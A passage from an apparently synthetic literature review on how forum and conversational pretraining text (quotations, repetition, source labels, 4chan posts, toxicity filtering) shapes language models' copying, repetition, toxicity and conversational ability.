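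Researchers tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, some models copied no better than models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the same repetition hurt performance by the equivalent of losing at most 15% of their parameters. Their induction heads had also deteriorated.

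Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage with a rough calculation. The 800-million-parameter model has a penalty of about 2.0 per token, and a model half its size has about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data perfectly, but this uses so much capacity that it predicts everything else like the smaller one. Its average penalty is then:

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

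This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorization even though memorization makes the model worse on new text. The harm is greatest at a moderate number of repeats, because a large amount of text repeated twice is too much to memorize and a tiny amount repeated a thousand times takes up little capacity.

These results are compatible with Şahin's because the repeats are in different places. When Tom quotes Jane's question on the page where she asked it, a model can use the copying rule, whatever the question was. If 30 separate articles each quote it once, the rule doesn't help, but memorizing the question does. A model that has memorized the question gains little from copying, even on a page with both the original and the quote, which may be why Hernandez and colleagues saw induction heads weaken.

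What a model learns from an archive's quotations therefore depends on how developers format the archive. Repeated quotations mainly encourage memorization when each post is a separate document, as in Dolma's treatment of Reddit comments, but they also give the model practice at copying when a document contains the whole thread.

Quotation is unlikely to cause as much damage as Hernandez and colleagues measured. Few posts attract 100 full quotations, and the named conversational sources make up less than 10% of most open corpora. Larger models may still be more vulnerable. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that when models trained on the same dataset several times, the harm from repetition grew faster than the number of repeats, and more steeply in larger models, although the models still learned something from repeated tokens.

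### Repetitive replies

Practice at copying could also lead a model to repeat itself. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured repetition as follows:

repetition = 1 − (distinct word pairs / all word pairs)

The three tomato articles, combined into one document without their headers, attribution lines and quote marks, contain 56 word pairs, of which 30 are distinct. This gives a score of 46%, compared with 4.5% for the human-written web text in the study. Ruth's article on its own scores zero because it contains each message only once. Real threads would usually score lower than 46%, since people trim what they quote.

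Li and colleagues sorted each of five datasets by repetition, divided it into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text generated more repetitive text, often with more than ten times as much repetition as their training data.

The researchers then trained models on complete datasets while hiding 60% of the repeated phrases from the attention heads. With Wikipedia text, this reduced repetition in the output from 47% to 10%, while hiding the same number of random tokens reduced it only to 38%. Hiding the repeated phrases also made the model worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising from 22 to 28, so some of the repetition had been useful.

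These models always chose the most likely next token, which produces loops much more often than choosing with some randomness. Llama 2 scored 48% before further training, 15% after training on ordinary instructions and answers, and 54% after training on more repetitive instruction data made from Wikipedia. Post-training could therefore weaken or strengthen a tendency that began with forum text.

Restating a user's question once is different from a model getting stuck in a loop and repeating its own output. Li and colleagues measured repetition in general, so their results can't show whether quotation encourages restatement.

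### Labels for who said what

Quotation may also help a model keep speakers apart, because attribution lines and quote marks show who said what. A model that uses these markers can better predict what each person would say, and can recognise Ruth's last line as an objection to Tom's advice.

Names can also help a model find the right text to copy. Suppose a document contains 20 messages, two of them by Tom, and the next reply is equally likely to quote any of them, starting at the message's first word. Without a name, the correct message has a probability of 1/20, which gives a penalty of 3.0. After "Tom wrote:", the probability is 1/2 and the penalty is 0.7. The name reduces the penalty by 2.3 once per quotation, while copying reduced it by 32.4 on Jane's short question. Training would therefore reward copying much more strongly than using the name, though names may also help the model predict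 the reply.

If a model did learn this, it might be better at following a pasted email exchange, or at remembering whether the user or the assistant had suggested something. None of the experiments on copying tested this. Real attribution lines are also unreliable, as Spencer warned, and some filters remove them. An assistant could easily learn to track speakers without quoted emails, because plays, interviews and chat logs label speakers more plainly, usually with a name before every turn, and post-training adds its own speaker markers.

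### Code, legal text and templates

Code and templates may provide so much repetition that quotation adds little. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to the development of induction heads in small Pythia models. Its examples of the most influential samples include XML, program code, LaTeX (a format for scientific documents), database rows and meaningless strings of repeated characters.

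They tested these estimates by retraining the models. Leaving out the most influential samples made induction heads develop later, and duplicating those samples made them develop sooner. These were at most 10% of the samples, and removing or duplicating random ones had little effect. But the heads eventually reached similar strength either way, and they still developed when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples during the critical period. If quotations work like other repetitive text, they may affect when a model learns to copy more than whether it does.

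Legal text is a weaker candidate for teaching a model to copy than lawyers' reuse of standard wording might suggest. Court opinions scored 2.8% for repetition in Li and colleagues' tests, below the 4.5% for web text. Much of the repetition in legal text is across documents, where it encourages memorization instead.

The Pile gives a rough upper limit on how much practice at copying comes from conversation. Its four named conversational sources make up 6.8% of the corpus after weighting, and Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7% of the tokens they used were predictable by copying. Even if every token in the conversational sources were predictable this way, those sources would supply only about a fifth of all such tokens. Forum pages in the Pile's web crawl would add to this, but most practice at copying must still come from other text.

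Code can teach a model how to copy, but it's less likely to teach it to repeat a person's words before answering them. Forum replies that quote a post do both. However, a base model may learn to do this only after an attribution line and a ">", and do nothing similar in an ordinary chat.

### An experiment on quotation

None of these experiments varies quotation while keeping the conversation the same. Şahin and colleagues come closest, but they treated a repeated variable name in a program the same as a quoted sentence. A better test would start with an archive that still has its References lines, put each thread into one document, and train otherwise identical models on four versions of the archive.

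| Version | What Tom's reply contains | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations kept | "Jane wrote:", her marked question, then his answer | The effect of ordinary quoting |
| Quotations stripped | Only his answer | The same conversation without repetition or labels |
| Speaker labels | "Tom, answering Jane:", then his answer | Labels without repetition |
| Quotations kept but not learned | The same text as the first version, with no penalty on quoted words | Whether the model must practise predicting quotations or only read them |

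Researchers would have to remove author headers from every version of the data, because the headers would identify the speakers even without quotations. Stripping quotations also makes threads shorter, so one set of models should train on the same number of threads and another on the same number of tokens. Researchers would need to repeat each comparison from several random starting points, both with threads alone and with threads mixed into the usual code and web pages.

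The tests should use conversations without ">" marks, since continuing Usenet formatting is weak evidence of how a model behaves in a chat. Researchers could measure how accurately each model repeats random sequences and how much of a user's wording it includes in an answer. To test speaker tracking, they could show each model a conversation between several people, with speaker labels in a style that none of the training versions used, and ask who made a particular suggestion. They could then give all the models the same post-training and repeat the tests.

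If quotations increased copying only in the models trained on threads alone, code and web pages would be enough to explain copying in ordinary models. If the increase also appeared in models trained on the full mixture, that would show that quotation has its own effect. If models trained on the labelled version tracked speakers better than those trained on the stripped version, and as well as those trained on the version with quotations, that would show that a model can learn who said what without the repeated text.

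## Experiments that change how much conversational text a model sees

Researchers have removed conversational text from training corpora in some experiments and added more in others, then compared the resulting models. These experiments are easier to run than a test of quotation alone, which would require a specially prepared archive. However, they used broad categories of text that included forum threads along with other sources.

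### Removing social text from the Pile

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) sorted the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full corpus and nine more, each with a different group removed. Their settings imply about 185 billion training tokens per model, so a model that lost one group trained on more text from the others.

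They then measured how often the models wrote toxic text. Each model continued every prompt 25 or 50 times, depending on the prompt type. Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, scored the continuations. For toxic and non-toxic prompts, the table gives the percentage of prompts that led to a toxic continuation. For prompts about gender, race or religion, it gives the percentage of continuations that were toxic.

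| Group removed | Share of the text | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Identity prompts | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 88.9 | 45.4 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Social | 1.2% | 85.4 | 47.2 | 4.7 | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | 89.0 | 49.4 | 4.8 | +4.2% |
| Books | 6.9% | 87.4 | 43.5 | 4.0 | −6.2% |
| OpenWebText2 | 6.9% | 88.0 | 42.1 | 4.3 | −5.2% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | 87.6 | 46.5 | 4.7 | +0.6% |
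| Common Crawl | 26.9% | 87.8 | 46.2 | 4.3 | −2.1% |

When Longpre and colleagues removed social text from the pretraining data, toxic continuations became about 4% less common after toxic prompts and 4% more common after non-toxic ones. They trained only one model on each mixture, so both changes could easily be chance.

Such a small group could hardly have produced a clear result. Suppose social text was toxic twice as often as the rest, and the models reproduced the proportions in their training text. Compared with a model trained without the group, the full model would write toxic text more often by a factor of

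0.012 × 2 + 0.988 × 1 = 1.012

A difference of 1.2% would be undetectable among swings of 4%. The experiment makes a large effect from this group unlikely, but it doesn't show what happens when half the training text is conversation, as in PaLM. The Wikipedia result complicates that conclusion, because removing Wikipedia raised the average by 4.2% even though it was only 2.1% of the text. Either a small source can have a large effect, or one model per mixture is too few to tell.

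The social group is also a poor substitute for forums. It includes Hacker News, the Ubuntu chat logs and the Enron emails, but also film and YouTube subtitles and the proceedings of the European Parliament. Hacker News makes up about an eighth of the group by size, or roughly 0.15% of the training text. (The group accounts for 4% of the Pile in the researchers' list of sources but only 1.2% in their results, perhaps partly because they deduplicated the corpus first.)

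Longpre and colleagues grouped Stack Exchange, the Pile's largest forum source, with code and mathematics. Removing that group therefore removed far more forum text, and the model's toxicity hardly changed either. But it also removed all the GitHub code, and removing the code could have hidden an effect of removing the forum text. Forum pages from Common Crawl remained in both versions.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on 27 sets of questions. Removing social text raised the average score by 0.4, while removing Common Crawl lowered it by 4.8 and removing books lowered it by 2.7. Without social text, scores fell by 3.7 on questions about web text and by 3.5 on common-sense questions, but all nine removals lowered both scores, so there is no sign that conversation was especially useful for either.

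### Adding conversational web pages

Maini, Dorna and colleagues, who estimated in *BeyondWeb* that 3.67% of RedPajama is conversational, also tested larger shares. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each, replacing randomly chosen web pages with conversational ones.

| Conversational share | Conversational tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% (random sample) | 0.7 billion | 43.2 |
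| 10% | 2 billion | 43.5 |
| 20% | 4 billion | 44.0 |
| 50% | 10 billion | 44.1 |

Raising the share of conversational text to 20% added 0.8 points, and the next 6 billion conversational tokens added only 0.1. Because each mixture has only one score and the differences are so small, the levelling-off is less certain than it looks in the table.

The scores come from 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense. The researchers gave the models five worked examples before each question because they were interested in back-and-forth conversation. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluation software compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, so the model doesn't write a reply. A model could improve on such a test by learning the layout of questions and answers, without talking to people any differently.

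The conversational pages came from four classes in *Organize the Web*: question-and-answer forums, FAQs, customer support and audio transcripts. Discussion forums and comment sections together form a separate class, whose pages could enter only through the random sample. That sample shrank as the conversational share grew, so the model with 50% "conversation" trained on only about half as much ordinary forum discussion as the baseline. Its score is evidence about the effect of training on questions and answers, but almost none about the effect of training on arguments.

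The researchers work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation. They conclude that matching conversational style is useful but not enough, which helps the company's case for its more elaborate methods.

In larger runs, Maini and colleagues tested a mixture in which 40% of the tokens came from web pages that a language model had rewritten as questions and answers. Models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 1.8 points higher when trained on this mixture than on plain RedPajama. That is twice the gain from natural conversational pages, but the scores aren't strictly comparable because the larger runs also included tests without worked examples. The question-and-answer format may have contributed to the gain, but so may the rewriting model's clear prose or its own knowledge.

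### Dialogues made from Wikipedia

Conversational training text can be made from ordinary documents. In *DocTalk*, Lee, Bonab and colleagues (2025) turned groups of up to three linked Wikipedia articles into dialogues. They treated each paragraph as something an assistant had said, and used a scoring model to order the paragraphs so that each could plausibly follow the last, often switching between articles. A small chatbot then wrote a question to go before each paragraph. This produced about 731,000 conversations averaging 82 turns each.

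The researchers trained the base model Mistral-7B on another 30 billion tokens, a quarter of them from these dialogues. In the comparison runs, that quarter came from either plain Wikipedia text or WikiDialog, an earlier collection of single-topic dialogues based on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned every model on conversations between people and chatbots.

One test, CoQA, asks a series of questions about a passage, some of which, such as "Who is she?", make sense only given earlier turns. The researchers scored answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, using F1, which combines precision (the proportion of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the proportion of the reference's words that the model produced).

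| Text in the varied quarter | Precision | Recall | F1 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Wikipedia | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 12.6 |
| WikiDialog | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 11.0 |
| DocTalk | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 9.5 |
| First 30 turns of each DocTalk conversation | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 9.1 |
| DocTalk without the reordering | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 12.1 |

DocTalk and plain Wikipedia had the same recall, so DocTalk's higher F1 came from leaving out unnecessary words. This shows that the model answered more concisely, but it is weaker evidence that the model kept better track of the conversation. More surprisingly, the last row shows that adding questions without reordering the paragraphs made the model worse than training on plain Wikipedia did, so a question-and-answer layout alone was not enough to help.

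The researchers also ran a test on 73 shopping conversations. A language model judged whether each reply covered the customer's wishes in both its introduction and its bullet points. DocTalk scored 0.33 and plain Wikipedia 0.25. The 30-turn version, which had done best on CoQA, scored 0.19. With so few conversations, some of these differences may be due to chance.

DocTalk is reasonable evidence that developers can improve a model's conversational skills without adding forum threads. It doesn't show that a model could learn to converse without any human dialogue, because Mistral-7B had already finished pretraining on data its developers have not disclosed, and Lee, Bonab and colleagues trained the scoring model on human and chatbot conversations. They didn't test forum text, so their results don't show whether real threads would have worked better or worse than the Wikipedia dialogues.

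### Learning the manner of a source

Adding forum text may not change how a model usually talks if the model learns to keep its sources apart. Suppose that 5% of a corpus comes from a newsgroup where 20% of replies contain an insult, and the rest from places where 1% do. A model that couldn't tell the sources apart would expect an insult with a probability of

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195

or about 2%. If the newsgroup's share doubled, this would rise to 2.9%. A model that recognised the newsgroup would predict 20% there and 1% elsewhere, whatever the newsgroup's share of the corpus. Researchers have studied this kind of separation by labelling each document with its source.

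In an early example, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), Salesforce researchers trained a model on text in which every sequence began with a code for its source, including codes for 45 subreddits. Given "My neighbor is" and the Relationships code, the model continued "a jerk and I don't know what to do". With the Legal code, it wrote that the neighbour was threatening to sue over the use of a swimming pool.

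Some of CTRL's control codes have misleadingly general names. According to *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, the Opinion code stands for r/changemyview, where people post a view and invite others to argue against it, and the Thought code stands for r/showerthoughts. Anyone who used the Opinion code therefore got text in the style of r/changemyview.

Keskar and colleagues also used the codes in reverse, to find which source made a given sentence most probable. The top three sources for "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." were r/legaladvice, r/personalfinance and r/frugal. The method was fragile, since deleting the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." moved r/unpopularopinion from first place to third. They published sample texts but no measurement of how reliably the codes changed the style. They trained the model on Reddit submissions, which are opening posts,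 so it could learn how people in a subreddit start a thread but not how they answer one another.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labeled each page by putting its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the labels out for the last 10%. Their model, with 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens, matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Scrambled domains worked too, so the researchers concluded that the labels help mainly by showing the model which documents come from the same source.

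Putting a web address before a prompt could steer the finished model. 4chan's address lowered the model's scores on four question-answering tests by 0.6 to 2.9 points, while a trivia site's address raised them by 1.1 to 6.2. This suggests that the model had learned how likely each kind of site was to give a correct answer.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia's web address to the prompt made the writing of a model trained with source addresses much less toxic. It also reduced toxicity in an ordinary model, though by less, so models can learn something about sources even from unlabeled training text. The toxicity test they describe used only Wikipedia's address. Trying 4chan's would have shown whether a forum's address also leads a model to reproduce that forum's hostility.

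Later experiments only partly agree with these results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. A model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on all 100 billion, but it had no clear advantage on tests without worked examples. The two-stage method that Gao, Wettig and colleagues used gave no overall improvement. Labels for a page's topic and format didn't speed up training, but they helped steer what the model wrote.

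To strengthen a label's influence, the researchers scored each possible next token with and without the label and exaggerated the difference:

score = score without label + *γ* × (score with label − score without label)

Setting *γ* to 1 is the same as only adding the label, and the researchers usually set it to 1.5. They used GPT-4o to rate the continuations of health and history prompts for qualities such as coherence and correctness. They didn't measure whether a forum label makes replies blunter or more argumentative, but the same method could test that.

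Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found in *Beyond URLs* (2025) that more detailed labels for quality, topic and format also speed up training. They noticed that the end of a web address often summarises the page, so the model can predict some of the text by copying from the label. A Usenet subject line would presumably have the same effect, and the Newsgroups line is already a source label. Shaoul and Westbury removed both lines when they stripped the headers from their corpus.

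Source labels may also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments with artificial languages in which models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at identifying the kind of text from a short, unlabelled prompt. With longer prompts, the two did equally well. If this carries over to real text, a model trained on labelled threads might have more trouble predicting whether a one-line question will get a courteous answer or a sarcastic one.

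Developers of large models have begun to use these labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training examples began with labels for their content type, language, domain and source. The content types it mentions are code, books, papers and web pages, so a forum post would probably count as a web page unless its domain or source label was more specific.

### Political Reddit and political news

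Feng, Park and colleagues compared Reddit with news sites in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on separate collections of left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from each source. They then tested whether each model agreed with the statements in a political questionnaire.

The models generally moved towards the politics of the added text, though most of the shifts were small. News articles also produced shifts, so the cause may not be specific to threads. The added text came at the end of training, which may have given it more influence than if it had been mixed in from the start.

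A model that agrees with a printed political statement hasn't necessarily become more likely to agree with the person it is talking to. RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, can't hold a conversation.

### Small models and short runs

Most of these experiments used models that were small even when the researchers trained them, and few of the tests resembled a conversation.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Test closest to conversation |
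|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5 billion | About 185 billion | Toxicity of continued prompts |
| *BeyondWeb*, conversational shares | 1 billion | 20 billion | Benchmarks with five worked examples |
| *DocTalk* | 7 billion | 30 billion, added to a finished base model | Questions that depend on earlier turns |
| Gao, Wettig and colleagues, main runs | 1.6 billion | 160 billion | Toxicity of unprompted text |
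| Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | Continued health and history prompts |

Of these studies, only DocTalk scored replies in multi-turn conversations, and it used no forum text. None of the studies, including Step 3.5 Flash (2026), varied the amount of forum text and then had the models converse.

The longest run in the table used about 185 billion tokens, while the developers of models such as Llama 4 and Gemma 3 used at least 14 trillion, about 75 times as many. One result suggests that larger models may be more sensitive to what is in their training text. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on web pages collected in different years and tested them on tasks from other years. Each year between the training pages and the task lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by an average of 0.41 points, but lowered a 20-million-parameter model's score by only 0.08.

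The larger model's performance loss remained even after the researchers fine-tuned it on examples from the right period. If the same is true of conversational manner, a large model could pick up more of a forum's habits than these small ones did, and post-training might not remove them completely. The comparison is loose, because old web pages differ from new ones in facts and names as well as style.

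## Experiments with hostile forum text

Usenet is known for its flame wars, so it is reasonable to ask whether models trained on forums learn to be hostile. The answer depends partly on how common hostility was in the threads, because a base model tends to produce hostile text about as often as it appears in its training data.

### How common hostility is in threads

Rates of hostility depend heavily on which text researchers study. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* covers about 500 million comments from eight platforms, including Usenet, Reddit, Facebook and Gab, a social network with few rules. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measures toxicity in two collections of web pages linked from Reddit, one of which OpenAI used to train GPT-2. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026)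 covers programmers' discussions. *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (Shankaran and Sharma, 2024) uses 1.1 million comments from eight subreddits that allow profanity. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* covers two subreddits that Reddit banned.

| Where | What the researchers counted | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub discussions | Conversations | 0.8% |
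| Web pages linked from Reddit | Documents | 2.1% and 4.3% |
| Facebook, news | Comments | 6% |
| Reddit, climate change and conspiracy theories | Comments | 7% each |
| Gab | Comments | 13% |
| Eight subreddits that allow profanity | Comments | About 21% |
| Two banned subreddits | Comments | 21% and 29% |

The researchers didn't all use the same classifier, so small differences between rows mean little. The large ones mostly reflect the choice of community. Shankaran and Sharma took the 100 top posts from subreddits such as r/facepalm, r/4chan and r/RoastMe (where people post photographs of themselves for strangers to insult). Their 21% is a poor guide to a gardening forum or to Dolma, whose developers left out banned subreddits and those with a lot of adult content.

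A programming newsgroup may have resembled GitHub, while a political one may have been closer to the Reddit rows or worse, so an average for all of Usenet would not describe either accurately. Most newsgroups also had no moderator, and moderation probably affects toxicity. When users of the two banned subreddits moved to Voat, a less regulated site, the toxic share of their comments rose from 21% to 30% in one community and from 29% to 36% in the other.

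### Whether threads get worse as they grow

In the eight subreddits, 27.9% of the replies to toxic messages were toxic, compared with 19.3% of the replies to other messages. The difference is smaller than the term "flame war" suggests, and some of it must come from subjects that make everyone angry. Civil messages were so much more common that they drew about three quarters of the toxic replies. The hostile replies in a model's training data from these threads would therefore mostly be directed at people who hadn't been hostile themselves.

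Shankaran and Sharma also estimated how much a reply's toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, depends on the messages above it. Raising the parent message's score from 0 to 1 raised the reply's predicted score by 0.13, and the same change in the message before the parent added 0.07. Average toxicity levelled off after a depth of about three replies.

Other researchers found more escalation. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* reports that toxic speech increases in longer conversations, consistently across platforms and decades. *The Chilling* (2025), a study of abuse aimed at journalists, reports that both attackers and bystanders became more toxic deeper in a conversation, while supporters appeared only in its early stages.

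On GitHub, the link between toxicity and conversation length was weak. Toxic conversations had a median of four comments, compared with three for the rest. An earlier study of about 900 conversations had found medians of 11 and 6. Some link would exist even without escalation, because a longer conversation has more chances to include a toxic comment. Length also doesn't measure reply depth, since a hundred people can all answer the opening post.

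These differences affect the training text that linearization produces. If hostility grows with depth, OPT's longest-chain rule would have increased the share of hostile text in its training data, but if hostility levels off after three replies, the effect would be small.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

Text seen at the end of training can greatly change how hostile a model's output is. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on either toxic or non-toxic web documents, then had each version write 25 continuations of every prompt. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic.

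| Further training | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 88% | 48% |
| Non-toxic documents | 9% | 59% | 23% |
| Toxic documents | 93% | 96% | 77% |

A final round of training on non-toxic documents reduced the model's toxic output, but the model still produced toxic text fairly often.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on a mix of C4, which they treated as clean, and posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which they treated as almost completely toxic. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. At each level, they trained two models with the OLMo-1B design (about a billion parameters) from different random starting points.

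They expected the added text to make hostility easier to control. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of *a* = max |*v*(*a*) · *v*(*b*)|, over every other concept *b*

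Each *v* is an arrow of length 1. The result is 0 if *a* is at right angles to everything else and 1 if it lies along the same line as another concept.

Suppose a model has to fit three concepts into a plane. If it spaces them evenly, their lines are 60° apart and each has an entanglement of 0.5, the cosine of 60°. If two of them are 30° apart and the third is at 75° to both, the third has an entanglement of 0.26 and the other two have 0.87. Developers who wanted to suppress the third concept could then push the activations away from it with relatively little effect on the other two.

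In a toy model with 12 artificial patterns and only four dimensions, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of them. For the larger models, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, each of which tried to recognise toxic statements from the activations of a single attention head. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none, and more of them were highly accurate. Toxicity had therefore become a little easier to detect inside the model, but this is only indirect evidence that its direction overlapped less with others.

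The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was a prompt asking for respectful text, and another was steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. They tested the models on Gehman and colleagues' prompts and on ToxiGen, a collection of benign and hateful statements about minority groups. Perspective API scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The last column shows the average penalty per token on ordinary web text, which rises if a method damages the model.

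| 4chan share and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Penalty on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10%, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0%, respectful prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10%, respectful prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 0%, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10%, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0%, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10%, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
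| 0%, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10%, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With any of the treatments it was less toxic, but at the higher steering strengths it was also damaged more. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean one, which had similar penalties (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 10% model was far better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen statements, which may partly explain the stronger result on that benchmark.

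Without steering, the models became steadily more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan text. The researchers chose 10% for their main comparison because it did best on these tests, so the table may slightly overstate its benefit. They advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

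Results from ordinary post-training matter more for assistants, since few developers steer activations. After training on demonstrations, the 10% model scored 37.6 on ToxiGen and 25.8 on RealToxicityPrompts, only slightly better than the clean model's 39.3 and 28.0. After direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, it scored 27.5 and 13.0, against the clean model's 38.9 and 29.7. The 10% model thus became a clearly less hostile assistant than the clean model, although it had written more hostile text as a base model. A finished assistant's good manners are therefore weak evidence of how much hostile text its developers used.

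Adding 4chan posts barely changed the models' general ability. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed between 0.51 and 0.52 at every share of 4chan text. On MMLU, with the number of training tokens held equal, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a share of 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Guessing would give 25%, so these small models scored too close to chance for MMLU to show a large loss of ability.

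### Filtering hostile text out

Besides the source-removal runs, Longpre and colleagues trained models of the same size on versions of C4 from which they had removed documents that the Perspective API scored as highly toxic. For one version, they removed the least toxic documents instead. They measured how often each model wrote toxic text, and how well it recognised toxic text after further training on labelled examples.

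| Documents removed | Text left | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7 |
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation. It lowered recognition scores only slightly on average, but on the hardest of the four recognition tests the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The researchers point out that question-answering scores may have fallen because there was less training text, but the reversed filter also removed text and scores went up.

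The experiments used Perspective API both to choose which documents to remove and to score the models' output, so a model could do well by avoiding words that the classifier rates as toxic, even if it remained unpleasant in other ways. The filters also removed much more than hostile conversation. Books were the most toxic part of the Pile, because novels contain swearing and sex. These runs are good evidence that a model's toxicity depends on its training text, but they don't show how much of that toxicity comes from forums.

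Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers worry more during pretraining about whether a model can recognize toxic text than about whether it generates it, since later methods can reduce toxic generation. The 4chan experiment supports this advice for the two tests it used. It doesn't show that developers should add hostile text to a corpus that already has plenty, because the experiment's clean models were trained on C4, which has almost none.

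For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues removed individual sentences instead of whole documents. They used labelled comments to train classifiers for hateful and sexual content, then compared two thresholds. Removing sentences that scored above 0.4 deleted 5.5% to 7.3% of the web text, while a threshold of 0.0004 deleted 29.1% to 34.9%. The lower threshold generally gave better benchmark scores, but they chose the higher one because they needed the text to reach their target size.

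This seems to contradict the question-answering losses in the table, but the two groups used different classifiers, tests and units of text. Soldaini and colleagues didn't report how hostile the resulting models were, so the comparison is about general ability.

The researchers applied the same sentence filter to Reddit comments. Given a comment such as "Are you an idiot? In hot weather they curl to save water", the filter might delete the first sentence and keep the second. The training text would then contain a civil correction where the original reply was insulting. A sentence filter can preserve the useful part of a hostile post, whereas a document filter has to keep or discard the whole post.

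### Popular posts and "brain rot"

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, studied another kind of supposedly harmful text, posts from Twitter/X. Neither of their two definitions of junk requires hostility.

Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had over 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o mini labelled posts as junk if they had superficial topics, such as conspiracy theories, or an attention-seeking style. The control posts were those it judged to be of high quality. The model's labels agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

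The researchers gave four finished assistants further pretraining on these posts, followed by a short round of instruction training. The engagement sets had only about 1.2 million tokens each. The researchers reported detailed scores for one of the assistants, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The "before" column gives scores for the same model with the instruction training but without the posts.

| Test | Before | Engagement: control | Engagement: junk | Quality: control | Quality: junk |
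|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Use of long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.0 |

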